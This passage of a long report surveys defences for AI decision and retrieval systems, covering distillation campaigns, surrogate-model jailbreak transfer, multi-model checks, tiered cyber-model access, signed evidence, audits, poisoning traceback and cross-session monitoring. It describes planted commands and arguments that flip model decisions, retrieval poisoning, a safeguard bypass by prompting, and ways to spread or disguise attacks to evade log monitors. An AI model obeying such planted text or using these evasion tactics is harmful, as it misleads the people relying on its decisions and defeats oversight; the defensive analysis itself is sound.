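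Angell and colleagues trained a surrogate using only the target's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks developed on the surrogate transferred better to the target. This is a problem for the defences in earlier sections, because a filter for harmful questions has nothing to block, and a detector of similar queries has nothing to match if the prompts are on different subjects.

Typed decision models should be fairly cheap to copy, because each reply gives a probability for every option instead of a single label. At Jev's price, 100,000 records of 1,000 tokens each would cost $4.20. It is not clear how many records a good surrogate would need, but one that only imitates a company's invoice checks should need far fewer than a copy of a general-purpose model.

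The companies' own reports show that limits on single accounts work badly against an organised copier. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. Even a limit of ten exchanges a day per account would have let them finish in just over two months.

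The accounts came from services that resell access to AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic identified the campaigns partly by checking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many variations of the same prompt.

The campaigns have since grown. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic described seven campaigns since February, one of which involved 151 million exchanges in about three months. Some companies also bought transcripts from resellers that had saved their customers' conversations, which a buyer can do without needing access to the target.

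In a joint advisory on distillation the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added that the copiers spread requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless and called distillation a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

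These campaigns show that a well-funded group can collect the answers needed to copy a model despite access restrictions. Their alleged purpose was to build competing models, so they are not evidence that anyone has used a copy to prepare attacks on Claude.

Limiting what each answer reveals may work better. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to text from Claude's reasoning, which the company had restricted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A typed decision model produces no written reasoning, so its operator could withhold only the probabilities, which honest customers need.

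### Checking with several models

A service can ask two or more models the same question and act automatically only if their answers agree. This should be a good defence against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to one model. In JevAdvBench, altered characters flipped 24.1% of Jev's decisions but at most 13% on any of the eight open models, so a second model would often disagree with Jev's wrong answer. Comparing answers would help much less against flawed arguments, which flipped at least 55% of correct decisions on every model.

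Multiplying two models' failure rates overestimates the protection from using them together. Wang and colleagues attacked 82 items that both Jev and the small open model strands-decider had answered correctly. The attacks flipped Jev's answers on 25 items and strands-decider's on 55. If the failures had been independent, about 17 items would have flipped on both models, but 23 did. Only two items flipped on Jev alone.

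Those searches were separate, so the overlap doesn't show that one set of comments would fool both models. But an attacker who knows which models a service uses could use those models, or copies of them, to search for a text that fools both. Keeping the choice of models secret would make this harder, though so few models are suitable that an attacker could practise on several likely ones.

A second model with a very different design should reduce the overlap, but the most different models in JevAdvBench were also among the least accurate. Jevhome-E and CLM choose an answer by comparing numerical representations of the text and the options. Commands transferred to them less well than to the other models, and CLM rarely chose the attacker's intended answer, so it would often disagree with Jev even when the attack made both answer incorrectly. But on requests without an attack, these two models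 were right only about half the time, compared with 92.9% for Jev, so either one would disagree with Jev on at least four in ten of them.

StartLux 4B-Instant is a more practical model to pair with Jev. It was right on 90.4% of the honest questions, so it would disagree with Jev on between 2.5% and 16.7% of them. Most of the benchmark's reference answers began as Jev's own repeated answers, which may inflate Jev's score. But flawed arguments, the attack that matters most here, flipped 81.6% of StartLux's correct decisions, so it would be a weak check against them.

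Requiring models to agree also helps an attacker who only wants to overload the human reviewers. Such an attacker needs to change only one model's answer, and each extra model gives them another chance to do so.

Defenders can also make use of transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* examines a check that first sends each prompt to small models. If a jailbreak makes one of them produce a harmful reply, the service can stop the prompt before it reaches the main model. This works best on attacks that transfer widely, which a second model's opinion tends to miss. But the check relies on recognising a harmful reply. If a small decision model wrongly returns "approve", the service can't recognise the error from that reply unless it already knows the right answer.

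## Restricting who may ask, who may supply evidence and who may hold the model

A second model offers little protection against a text that misleads both models, so an operator may prefer to stop the attacker from sending it. The operator can restrict who may ask questions, supply evidence, or hold a copy of the model. Many people need only one of these permissions. A job applicant supplies evidence but doesn't write the question, and a saboteur may ask about pumps without supplying evidence.

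### What an identity check can do

A guardrail that checks only the question can't distinguish the saboteur from the maintenance crew, but an identity check adds information about the person. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use the plant's AI, one of them is a saboteur, and the check admits 90% of honest applicants but only 10% of saboteurs. The odds that an admitted user is a saboteur then fall ninefold, to about one in 90,000.

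The same check turns away about 1,000 honest people for a 90% chance of stopping one saboteur. That would be far too many if users were asking for train times, but might be reasonable if they were asking for a list of weak points in a power grid. Services therefore sort users into tiers and apply the strict checks only to people who ask for dangerous capabilities.

Identity checks also make bans more effective. The resellers who copied Claude replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned, but a second passport is much harder to get than a second e-mail address. However, a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends, and a criminal can pay someone else to pass the check.

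### Access to the most capable models in late 2026

The best-documented checks are in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same skill to find flaws. These checks apply to general-purpose models, not to typed decision models.

Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small group of trusted partners. The latest pair, version 5.2, came out on 9 November. TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that organisations doing general software or office work cannot get access to Mythos.

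Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Verified professionals can apply for fewer blocks. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
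| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations in the upper two tiers must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. The company bans uses including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. It keeps most participants' data so that staff can review automated warnings, and it can withdraw access at any time. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's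 government cloud region.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that the company had divided it into Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI released its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, first to a select group of Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

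As of June, the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* let customers use the access only for their own internal security work, on systems they owned or had permission to test. Customers couldn't resell it or build it into a product, and signing a contract didn't guarantee access to the specialised model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

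The contract appears in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of the application form. It makes customers responsible for everything done with their credentials. If misuse of those credentials harms a third party, most customers must also cover what OpenAI has to pay. Unlike an identity check alone, this gives a company a financial reason to watch its own staff.

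### Misuse prevented and honest users shut out

Neither company's access terms include a measurement of how much misuse the checks prevent. OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to stop all misuse, but believes they significantly reduce risk when combined with its other safeguards.

Some of the rules address known weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's earlier cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Keys in the Defense tier now expire within seven days, and from 15 December the tier will not accept them. But the tier is open to people who earn rewards for reporting security flaws. Another attacker from those cases, who extorted companies, claimed to have earned such rewards legitimately, so a record like that could help an attacker get in.

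A restriction also achieves little if a freely available model can do the same work. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber probably withholds more capability, because Bot Mutiny reports that the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model.

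The evidence that honest users lose access is clearer. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. At Fable 5's launch, it expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted routine coding more often. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), who is familiar with professional break-in testing, describes running into an earlier version of the blocks.

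Applying for access doesn't solve this for everyone. Independent researchers can't apply above the Defense tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to reach the Red Team tier, and reviews for that tier are taking longer than the two-week target. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists an organisation's legal environment, and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access, as possible reasons for refusal, so an honest team could be refused because of where it works.

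The largest exclusion happened on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Who may write to which field or collection

Checking who asks questions does nothing about a false document in the collection, so the operator also has to decide who may add, change or delete each kind of evidence. These should be separate permissions. A council might let every department add water reports but let only an archivist delete them, because a missing report is harder to notice than a forged one.

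Few researchers have worked on this. Xu and colleagues found four defence papers that mainly protect the collection itself. Two of them trace a bad answer back to its source afterwards. The other two are D-RAG, which spreads control over access and records of origin across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on where a document came from than on whether it looks unusual.

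A digital signature is the standard way to prove where a document came from. A laboratory keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of its report. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this text, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

If the town in the well example accepts only reports signed by the four laboratories it hired, the forged "clean" reports don't count and the probability of contamination stays at 0.94. But if the attacker steals the signing key of a laboratory that reported "contaminated" and replaces its report with a "clean" one, the town has two reports of each kind and the probability falls to 0.50. A bribed laboratory could do the same with its own key.

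Signatures on individual reports don't reveal deletions either. If the laboratory includes a serial number in each signed report, a gap in the numbers shows that something is missing. The town also needs a list that ties each key to a real laboratory, since an attacker can generate a thousand keys as easily as a thousand accounts. But a resident who notices a strange taste in the water has no recognised key, so a rule that accepts only listed keys would exclude an honest and possibly early warning.

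Another option is to wait before using new material. If reviewers have a 20% chance of finding a planted document on any given day, only about 4% of planted documents would remain after two weeks. If the daily chance is only 1%, about 87% would remain. Waiting therefore helps only if somebody is likely to find the document in the meantime, and a false document like those in the MIRAGE experiments might easily survive. A genuine report that the well has become contaminated would also arrive two weeks late. The town could let warnings through at once and delay only reassuring reports, but then a rival water company could get the well closed with a forged warning.

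### Keeping the question and options away from third parties

An operator can also stop outsiders from writing any part of the question. With a typed decision model, the operator's own software can supply the question and options and put everything from outside into the state. This blocks attacks that reword the question, leave out an option or give an option a misleading description.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to security firms that want to serve clients. The firm's staff must operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic has not yet opened applications for products that let clients give the model their own instructions.

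The separation is easy to break by accident. If an online marketplace asks a model which product best matches a customer's request and uses the sellers' product descriptions as the options, every seller can write part of the question. The marketplace could instead use neutral option names and put the descriptions in the state, but the sellers would still control some of the evidence.

Even a well-enforced separation between the question and the evidence has limits, because the model receives both as text and has to be trained to tell them apart. In JevBreak and *Same Facts, Different Decision*, attackers who couldn't change the question or options still succeeded in about a third of cases against Jev.

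### What an attacker gains from published weights

Many developers publish the weights of their models, so anybody can download and run them. An attacker can then search without an account, fee or limit, and can search more efficiently. In the pressure example with 900 readings, somebody who sees only the network's output can measure each reading's effect by changing one reading at a time. This takes 901 queries including the original, or three months at ten queries a day. Somebody with the weights can calculate all 900 effects in a single backward pass through the network.

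The copy is also an exact surrogate model. In the earlier transfer example, only 32% of the forger's invoices passed, because most of those that worked on the surrogate failed on the target. If the surrogate is a copy of the target and the forger knows the question and options, nearly all of those that work on the surrogate also work on the target, and about 80% of the invoices pass.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, measured what different levels of access add. They attacked a system that links facts from documents into a graph and uses the graph to find evidence. The attacker altered a few words in each question so that the search would miss useful passages. These are the average results with the language model LLaMA3-8B:

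| Attacker's access | Answer score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.8 | – |
| Sees which passages the search ranks highest | 19.8 | 11.0 |
| Also has the search network's weights | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Can also delete links between facts | 13.9 | 16.9 |

An attacker without the weights cut the score by more than a third, and having them increased the damage by almost half. Letting the attacker delete evidence added little, perhaps because the altered questions had already hidden much of it. The experiment also shows why an operator should check each component. If a company uses a closed language model with a search network whose weights are public, an attacker can practise on the search network alone.

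Publishing the weights also makes the other restrictions on asking dangerous questions largely useless. Fable and Mythos share a model, so anyone holding Fable's weights could run that model without the separate filters. Bans and identity checks have no effect on a model that runs on the user's own computer, and nobody can recall the copies if a serious problem appears later.

Keeping the weights closed does much less to protect an automated decision, because an attacker can still practise through an ordinary account or on a similar model.

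### The case for open weights

Defenders need access to a model's internals for many of the same reasons as attackers. Outsiders need the weights to run white-box attacks, which test the worst case. Bayesian neural networks looked resistant to attack until Feng, Rudner and colleagues reran the published code and found errors in it. Some defences need the weights too. For example, a customer can't add the Fisher-information penalty to a hosted model, because it has to be part of the training.

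Without open models, outsiders would also know much less about typed decision models. JevBench, for example, tested only open models.

Holding the weights also gives a customer control. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Its model stays the same after testing, whereas a provider can replace a hosted model with a version that has different weaknesses. The June suspension would not have stopped anyone who already had the weights of a different model on their own servers.

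A developer can get some outside testing without publishing the model's weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic set up a scheme for security researchers to report ways around them. The Amazon researchers found a way around them just by prompting the model. But the developer still chooses what such testers may see, and may prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

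Whether to keep the weights closed therefore depends on how much harm the model's answers could do. If true answers could help somebody attack a power grid, it is hard to avoid keeping the weights closed, because every check on who may ask depends on it. The case for openness is much stronger for a model that sorts invoices, because secrecy protects less and outside testing is more useful.

### An insurer's claim assessor

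Suppose a home insurer uses a hosted typed decision model to assess claims for water damage. The policy covers a pipe that burst suddenly but not one that leaked slowly. Staff write the question and the options, and the insurer pays automatically if the model gives "burst" a probability of at least 0.85. The insurer has restricted each part of the system as far as it can:

| Part | Who controls it | Attack that remains |
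|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Claims staff | An employee words the question to favour one answer |
| Policy record | The insurer's database | Somebody with access alters it |
| Weather on the day | A weather service that signs its data | Somebody steals the service's key |
| Plumber's report | The plumber, who sends it directly | The claimant bribes the plumber |
| Statement and photographs | The claimant | The claimant lies or includes a text that misleads the model |
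| Model | The hosting company | The claimant practises through another account |

Requiring two employees to approve any change to the question would make the attack in the top row harder. Identity checks are easier for an insurer than for most services because it already knows its policyholders. However, a known customer can still lie, and so can someone who steals a customer's login.

The claimant's evidence is the hardest to restrict, because the claimant is often the only person who saw what happened, and ignoring the statement altogether would discard that account. Suppose half of all claims are for real bursts and half are for slow leaks. Everyone with a burst pipe says so, and 30% of those with a slow leak lie and say the same. The others tell the truth, perhaps because they don't know that the policy excludes slow leaks. The plumber identifies the cause correctly 90% of the time.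 If the claimant delivers the plumber's report, the liars make sure that it lists the cause as a burst.

| Evidence used, all of it saying "burst" | Probability of a real burst | Share of slow leaks with this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, and a report delivered by the claimant | 75% | 30% |
| Statement, and a report sent by the plumber | 97% | 3% |
| Report sent by the plumber, no statement | 90% | 10% |

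If the claimant delivers the report, an exact reasoner that allows for forgery gives a probability of 75%, so even honest claims have to go to staff. A model that trusted the report would give 97% and pay out on 30% of slow leaks. Having the plumber send the report reduces that share to 3%. But ignoring the claimant's statement as well raises it to 10%, because most people with slow leaks would have described them honestly, and the insurer loses that information.

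The statement also protects people whose plumber made a mistake. If the plumber wrongly reports a "slow leak", the probability of a burst is 10% based on the report alone, but 27% with a statement that the pipe burst. That is too low for automatic payment, but it is a good reason for somebody at the insurer to look at the claim. A person who can't add evidence can't correct the record, which is unfair and leaves the record inaccurate. The same applies to job applicants and to patients describing their symptoms.

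The insurer can instead have claimants fill in a form that asks for the date, the room and a cause from a fixed list. This leaves no space for the flawed arguments and commands that worked so well in JevAdvBench. A claimant can still lie on the form. An unusual accident may not fit it, so the insurer should keep a free-text box that only staff read. Staff would then have more to read, and a persuasive argument might mislead them too.

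The claimant can't see the model's weights, but can open an account with the same hosting company and practise on a guess at the insurer's question. Keeping the real question private makes this less reliable, since the attack texts in *FlipJev* usually worked poorly on other tasks. If the insurer moved to an open model on its own servers, the claimant could practise without an account, but the insurer could retrain the model on altered claims from its own files.

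## Auditing evidence, queries and answers

The insurer's restrictions do not prevent some attacks, such as someone bribing a plumber or a claimant practising through another account. An audit is a search for such attacks or the weaknesses that allow them. An operator can attack its own system before deploying it, and check the evidence, queries and answers once it is running.

### Attacking the system before it goes into use

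The JevBreak results showed that accuracy on honest cases is a poor guide to performance under attack. Birur and colleagues also counted the records that a model answered correctly and on which none of their attacks worked. Jev 1.14 fell from 99.2% accuracy on honest cases to 39.6% on this measure, and gpt-6-luna fell from 95.0% to 1.7%.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports a similar gap on 1,440 other tasks. Three of its four models were right more than 93% of the time without an attack, but an attacker with two attempts per task succeeded more than 70% of the time against all four. One attempt planted a false conclusion and the other false evidence. Each worked on some tasks where the other failed, so testing only one kind of attack would have missed weaknesses in every model. In *DecisionRobust*, the model that best resisted small edits to the evidence answered wrongly after 11.4% of them,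 but 55.3% of planted commands steered it to the attacker's answer.

Birur and colleagues recommend testing the exact task, model version and interface that the operator will use, and repeating the tests after every update. An update can leave a weakness in place or make it worse. Hu and colleagues compared two pairs of open models, where the versions in each pair differed in their later training. In one pair, attacks flipped 45.7% of decisions with or without the extra training. In the other, the version with more training and a reasoning step followed planted commands more often.

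An auditor also has to discard edits that changed the right answer. In Hu and colleagues' *DecisionRobust*, two other language models answered each edited question without seeing the original answer, and an attack counted only if both still gave that answer. This check cut the measured success rate on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. On one set of questions about which passage was relevant, it cut the rate from 98.0% to 20.4%.

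A small test can't rule out a high success rate, even if every attack in it fails. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With fifteen failures, one for each record in a JevBreak task, it could still be nearly 20%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes, and even then the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, while a real attacker can look for a better one.

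### How few observations hold up a conclusion

Attack tests show how a model handles bad evidence, but not how much a particular conclusion depends on a few records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how few observations an analyst would have to remove to reverse a study's result. Trying every combination is impractical. With 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and checking them all at one second each would take 33 years.

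Their shortcut uses each observation's influence ψᵢ, the effect of a small change in its weight, which attackers also use to rank records. Removing a set of observations S then has roughly this effect:

change in the result ≈ −(the sum of ψᵢ over the observations in S)

The analyst sorts the observations by influence and removes those that most support the conclusion, until the predicted change is large enough to reverse it. The analyst then reruns the analysis once without them. If the conclusion reverses, removing those observations is enough to reverse it. If it doesn't, removing some other set might still reverse it.

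In the Mexican microcredit trial, Broderick and colleagues found that one record out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on profit was positive or negative. In a study of the US health programme Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed some of the results. Removing 5% or even 10% did not reverse other conclusions.

More data doesn't necessarily protect a conclusion against the removal of a small share of the data. Suppose a million measurements follow a normal distribution whose average is 0.02 standard deviations above zero. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors from zero and looks very secure. But removing the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which makes it negative. The same would happen with ten million measurements. The average changes sign because the effect is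 small compared with the variation between measurements, even though nothing is wrong with the data or the model.

Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the method to posteriors estimated by MCMC. They estimate each observation's influence from samples the analyst already has. This took less than five seconds for an analysis that had taken three minutes to run. For a simple model of the microcredit data, the method predicted that removing at most 0.1% of the records would reverse the sign of the effect, and a rerun confirmed the reversal.

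The method was less reliable for hierarchical models, which share information between groups. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on a study of drought and tree deaths with 87,390 observations from across Europe. It predicted that removing 0.17% of the data could produce a clear effect in the opposite direction, but reruns showed that it took 1%. Such errors make a conclusion look more fragile than it is, so an operator should rerun the analysis before acting on a warning. The radon model that Naveiro and colleagues attacked is also hierarchical, and removing seven homes from its data did reverse the decision. A regulator who had run an influence audit first could have taken more measurements before deciding.

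Such a warning doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the data, because honest data can be just as fragile. In the well example, the three forged "clean" reports lowered the probability of contamination to 0.20. An influence audit would show that removing two "clean" reports brings it back to 0.80. But all four "clean" reports have the same influence, so the audit doesn't reveal which one is honest.

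A larger attack can make a false conclusion look solid. If the attacker forges ten reports, the town would have to remove nine "clean" reports to reverse the conclusion. If the attacker instead deletes the three "contaminated" reports, only one "clean" report is left. The audit would show that the conclusion depends on that report, but not that three others had existed or what they contained.

### Records of origin and tracing a wrong answer

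An auditor needs an older record of the collection to find deletions. The town could keep a dated list of every report and its source, along with a copy of each report, where the collection's editors can't change them. Comparing the list with the current collection would reveal any report that had since disappeared, and the town could restore it from the copy. A report that somebody deleted before the town made its first copies would still be missing.

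The town should also record which documents the AI read for each answer. If a report later turns out to be forged, the town can find the residents who received answers based on it and correct those answers.

Investigators often start from a wrong answer and trace it back to the document that caused it. Xu and colleagues found two papers on this. The first, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presents a system called RAGForensics. A user reports a question and its wrong answer. The system repeats the search and asks a language model whether each of the five selected passages pushes towards that answer. It sets aside those that do and searches again until it has five that don't. Against three attacks on three collections, it classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones.

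RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make an AI refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on two collections. Instructions inside those texts misled the model checking them.

The RAGOrigin system gives each suspect text three scores: how similar it is to the question according to the search network, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it pushes a stand-in model towards the reported answer. It averages the scores, splits the texts into two groups, and treats the higher-scoring group as planted. In the main tests of nine attacks on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1%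 of the time. Each trace took about two seconds and cost a small fraction of a cent.

These results are impressive, but tracing starts only after someone notices that an answer is wrong, and a resident who is wrongly told that the well is clean will probably believe it.

Tracing also identifies the texts that led to an answer, true or false. RAGForensics tells its language model to ignore the facts. If an attacker reported a correct warning about the well as a mistake, the system would probably flag the genuine reports behind it, and automatic deletion would complete the attack. The RAGOrigin tests assume that users report errors honestly. A person should therefore check the flagged texts before anyone deletes them.

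Newer methods work on smaller pieces of text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes one that looks for the exact span of characters responsible for an answer, which would help if somebody had altered one sentence in a genuine report. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also covers tools that link each statement in an answer to its supporting evidence. An auditor could use these tools on important answers without waiting for a complaint.

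### Reviewing queries across sessions and accounts

Tracing doesn't help with a malicious user who wants true answers, because there is no wrong answer to report. The signs of such an attack are in the queries, and may be spread over many sessions and accounts. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related activity from different accounts as it arrives. When a group passes a set threshold, a language model reads the conversations together and judges whether they belong to one campaign. The monitor can connect questions that have the same purpose but different wording, which a detector of similar queries can't do.

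Reading everything together can also hide an attack. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a language model that read the full log found only 5 of 12 attacks that were invisible in any single session. In some other scenarios, the researchers disguised most of the 20 to 40 sessions as authorised work. The model took the whole log for routine work with a few oddities, even though at least one session still looked suspicious on its own. The researchers propose passing on only the most surprising sessions, much as Brown and colleagues kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts.

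Methods for reviewing logs are still quite new. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure with example code because researchers had no standard approach. Until they have one, two reviewers could easily draw different conclusions from the same log.

A reviewer also needs logs that were recorded and kept. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI by default keeps prompts and responses from its API for 30 days to check for abuse, unless the law requires longer. Some customers can get approval to have nothing retained. Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier has flagged suspicious activity, and customers can opt out. Its logs of who accessed which data are off by default.

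An attacker could split a task into ten questions and ask one every two weeks, over 18 weeks. A 30-day log would contain at most three of them at any time, and a 90-day log at most seven. If the town discovers a forged report after two months, a 30-day log also won't show who received the earliest false answers.

Keeping logs longer also creates risks. A medical service's log contains people's symptoms, and anyone who steals it gets all of them at once. Short retention protects honest users from such theft and from an operator that might later use the log for something else.

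A possible compromise is to delete the text early and keep a summary. Magnet's inventory could work this way, since it only has to record which components of an attack a user has obtained. But nobody can search a summary for something it left out, so if experts identify a new kind of attack in June, they can't look for it in inventories from January.

Summarizing use across all customers protects privacy better. The operator could count how many accounts ask about each subject and leave out any subject with fewer than, say, 50 accounts. The counts would reveal a sudden rise in questions about forged invoices, or a large copying campaign, but they would miss a lone saboteur, whose questions would either fall below the limit or be counted with those of the maintenance crews.

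### Random review and review by stakes

The simplest audit of answers is to pick some at random and have a person check them. If the reviewer checks a share *r* of decisions and recognises every steered one, the chance of catching at least one of *n* steered decisions follows the same formula as an attacker's independent guesses:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share reviewed | 1 steered decision | 10 steered decisions | 100 steered decisions |
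|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Random review therefore works fairly well against a fraudster who has to repeat the attack many times. It also gives the operator an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which complaints can't, because people rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. The sample has to include confident answers, because a service that checks only answers below its confidence threshold would miss any attack that produced a confident answer.

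The table assumes that reviewers recognise every steered decision they check. If they recognise only half, reviewing 1% of decisions gives a 39% chance of catching at least one of 100 steered ones. They could recognise a far smaller share when the evidence is forged, since someone who reads the same forged plumber's report as the AI will probably reach the same conclusion. The reviewer needs to go back to the source, for example by phoning the plumber.

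Random review is nearly useless against a single valuable attack. In one of JevBreak's cases, the evidence was a real password or key that somebody had left in public code. The researchers queried each of seven models 15 to 18 times and, for every one, found a sentence that made it dismiss the finding as a placeholder or test value. A thief might need only one such mistake to break in, and a 1% review would miss it 99% of the time. Birur and colleagues make the related point that audits by sampling rely on errors being spread out, whereas an attacker can choose where they occur.

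The operator can instead review the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, 100 of them for more than $20,000. Reviewing those 100 takes about as many checks as reviewing 1% at random, and covers every forged claim above $20,000. For suspected passwords, an operator could review every "harmless" verdict and let the warnings through automatically, since a false warning usually wastes only some time.

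A fixed cut-off has an obvious weakness, because a fraudster who learns of it can claim $19,900. It is better to let the chance of review rise with the amount. If a successful fraud gains G and getting caught costs the fraudster L, the attempt stops being worthwhile on average once the chance of getting caught reaches

r = G / (G + L)

With L at $50,000, a review rate of 1% is enough to deter a false claim for $500, but deterring a false claim for $50,000 takes a rate of 50%. This calculation only works for people who fear getting caught. L is close to zero for someone who uses a stolen identity, and a saboteur may not care about money. The most harmful decisions therefore need a review every time.

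### Outside auditors and the access they need

An operator that audits itself has a reason not to look too hard. An outsider has less reason to go easy, at least if the operator doesn't choose and pay the auditor, but usually has less access as well. Each audit requires something different:

| Audit | What an outside auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Attack tests | Permission to attack, enough queries, and the real questions, options and threshold |
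| Influence measures | Every observation and the statistical model |
| Tracing | The whole collection, and use of its search and language models |
| Query review | Logs from all accounts, covering as long as an attack might last |
| Answer review | The original evidence, and a way to check it with its source |

None of these requires the model's weights, though having them makes attack tests stronger. Broderick and colleagues could audit the microcredit trial because they had its full dataset. Birur and colleagues had less access, so they couldn't establish why gpt-6-luna was easier to attack through one interface than through the other. Finding out would require the vendor's cooperation or a way to run the same weights under controlled conditions.

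The auditor should choose the sample, because a clean result means very little if the operator picks which logs or decisions to hand over. The auditor also has to know which version of a hosted model it tested, because the provider may have replaced that version by the time the report comes out.

Giving outsiders this much access creates risks. An auditor with the insurer's questions, threshold and successful attack texts has the information a fraudster would want, and one with the full logs can read customers' private questions. To reduce these risks, the auditor could work on the operator's computers, with names removed from the logs, and publish success rates but not the texts that worked. Removing names makes it harder to connect accounts that belong to one person, so the operator should replace each person's name with a consistent code.

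### When the harm comes before the audit

An attack test can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, but most of the other audits find an attack only after it has worked. At a 1% review rate, an average of 99 steered decisions get through before reviewers catch one. If each approves a false $500 claim, the insurer has lost $49,500 by then. A late discovery is still useful, because the insurer may recover some of the money and can trace the other claims if it kept the records.

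An operator can sometimes avoid the loss by waiting. If the insurer holds every large payment for two days to review the claim, the same check prevents the fraud instead of discovering it afterwards. Honest claimants also get their money two days later, which is a hardship for someone with a flooded kitchen.

Some harm happens before an audit can be done. A command may delete a server's files within seconds. If the AI wrongly tells a town that its well is clean, people will drink the water that day. An audit could later identify the forged laboratory report, but somebody has to check the report before the well opens if those people are to be protected.
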